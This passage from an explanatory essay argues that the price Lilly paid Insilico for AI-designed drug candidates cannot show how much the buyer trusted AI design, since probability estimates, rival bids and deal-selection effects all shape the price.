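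### Why the price cannot settle the question

A buyer's valuation of a drug depends on its chance of success and what it would earn. Suppose Lilly thought a drug had a 6% chance of approval and would be worth $1.5 billion today if approval were certain. Ignoring development costs, Lilly would pay up to $90 million, the same as for a drug with a 9% chance that would be worth $1 billion. An outsider who sees only the $90 million cannot tell whether Lilly was optimistic about the drug's chance of approval or about its earnings.

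Even knowing that Lilly had used 9% would not show what it was paying for. Lilly might have chosen that figure because the animal data were unusually good, or because it believed that AI-designed molecules fail less often than their data suggest. Only the second reason involves trust in AI beyond the evidence for the particular molecule. The success rates of AI-designed drugs so far provide some support for that belief in Phase I but little in Phase II.

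The price also depends on who else was bidding. If Lilly had valued the package at $200 million and the next bidder had valued it at $110 million, Lilly could have won with an offer of $115 million. The payment would then reflect the other bidder's valuation more than Lilly's. If Insilico had needed cash or wanted a famous partner, it might have accepted less than either it or Lilly thought the drugs were worth.

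Comparisons with other deals have a similar weakness. AI companies tend to choose well-understood targets, and buyers pay more for those. A database of deals could therefore show higher prices for AI-designed drugs even if buyers didn't care how the drugs were designed. It could also show lower prices if AI companies sold their drugs earlier in development.

Lilly's internal records would be better evidence. Its scientists probably estimated each licensed drug's chance of success, and their notes would show whether they raised any estimate because of Insilico's methods. Publishing the split of the $115 million between the drugs and the research would also help, because it would show how much Lilly paid for work Insilico had not yet done.
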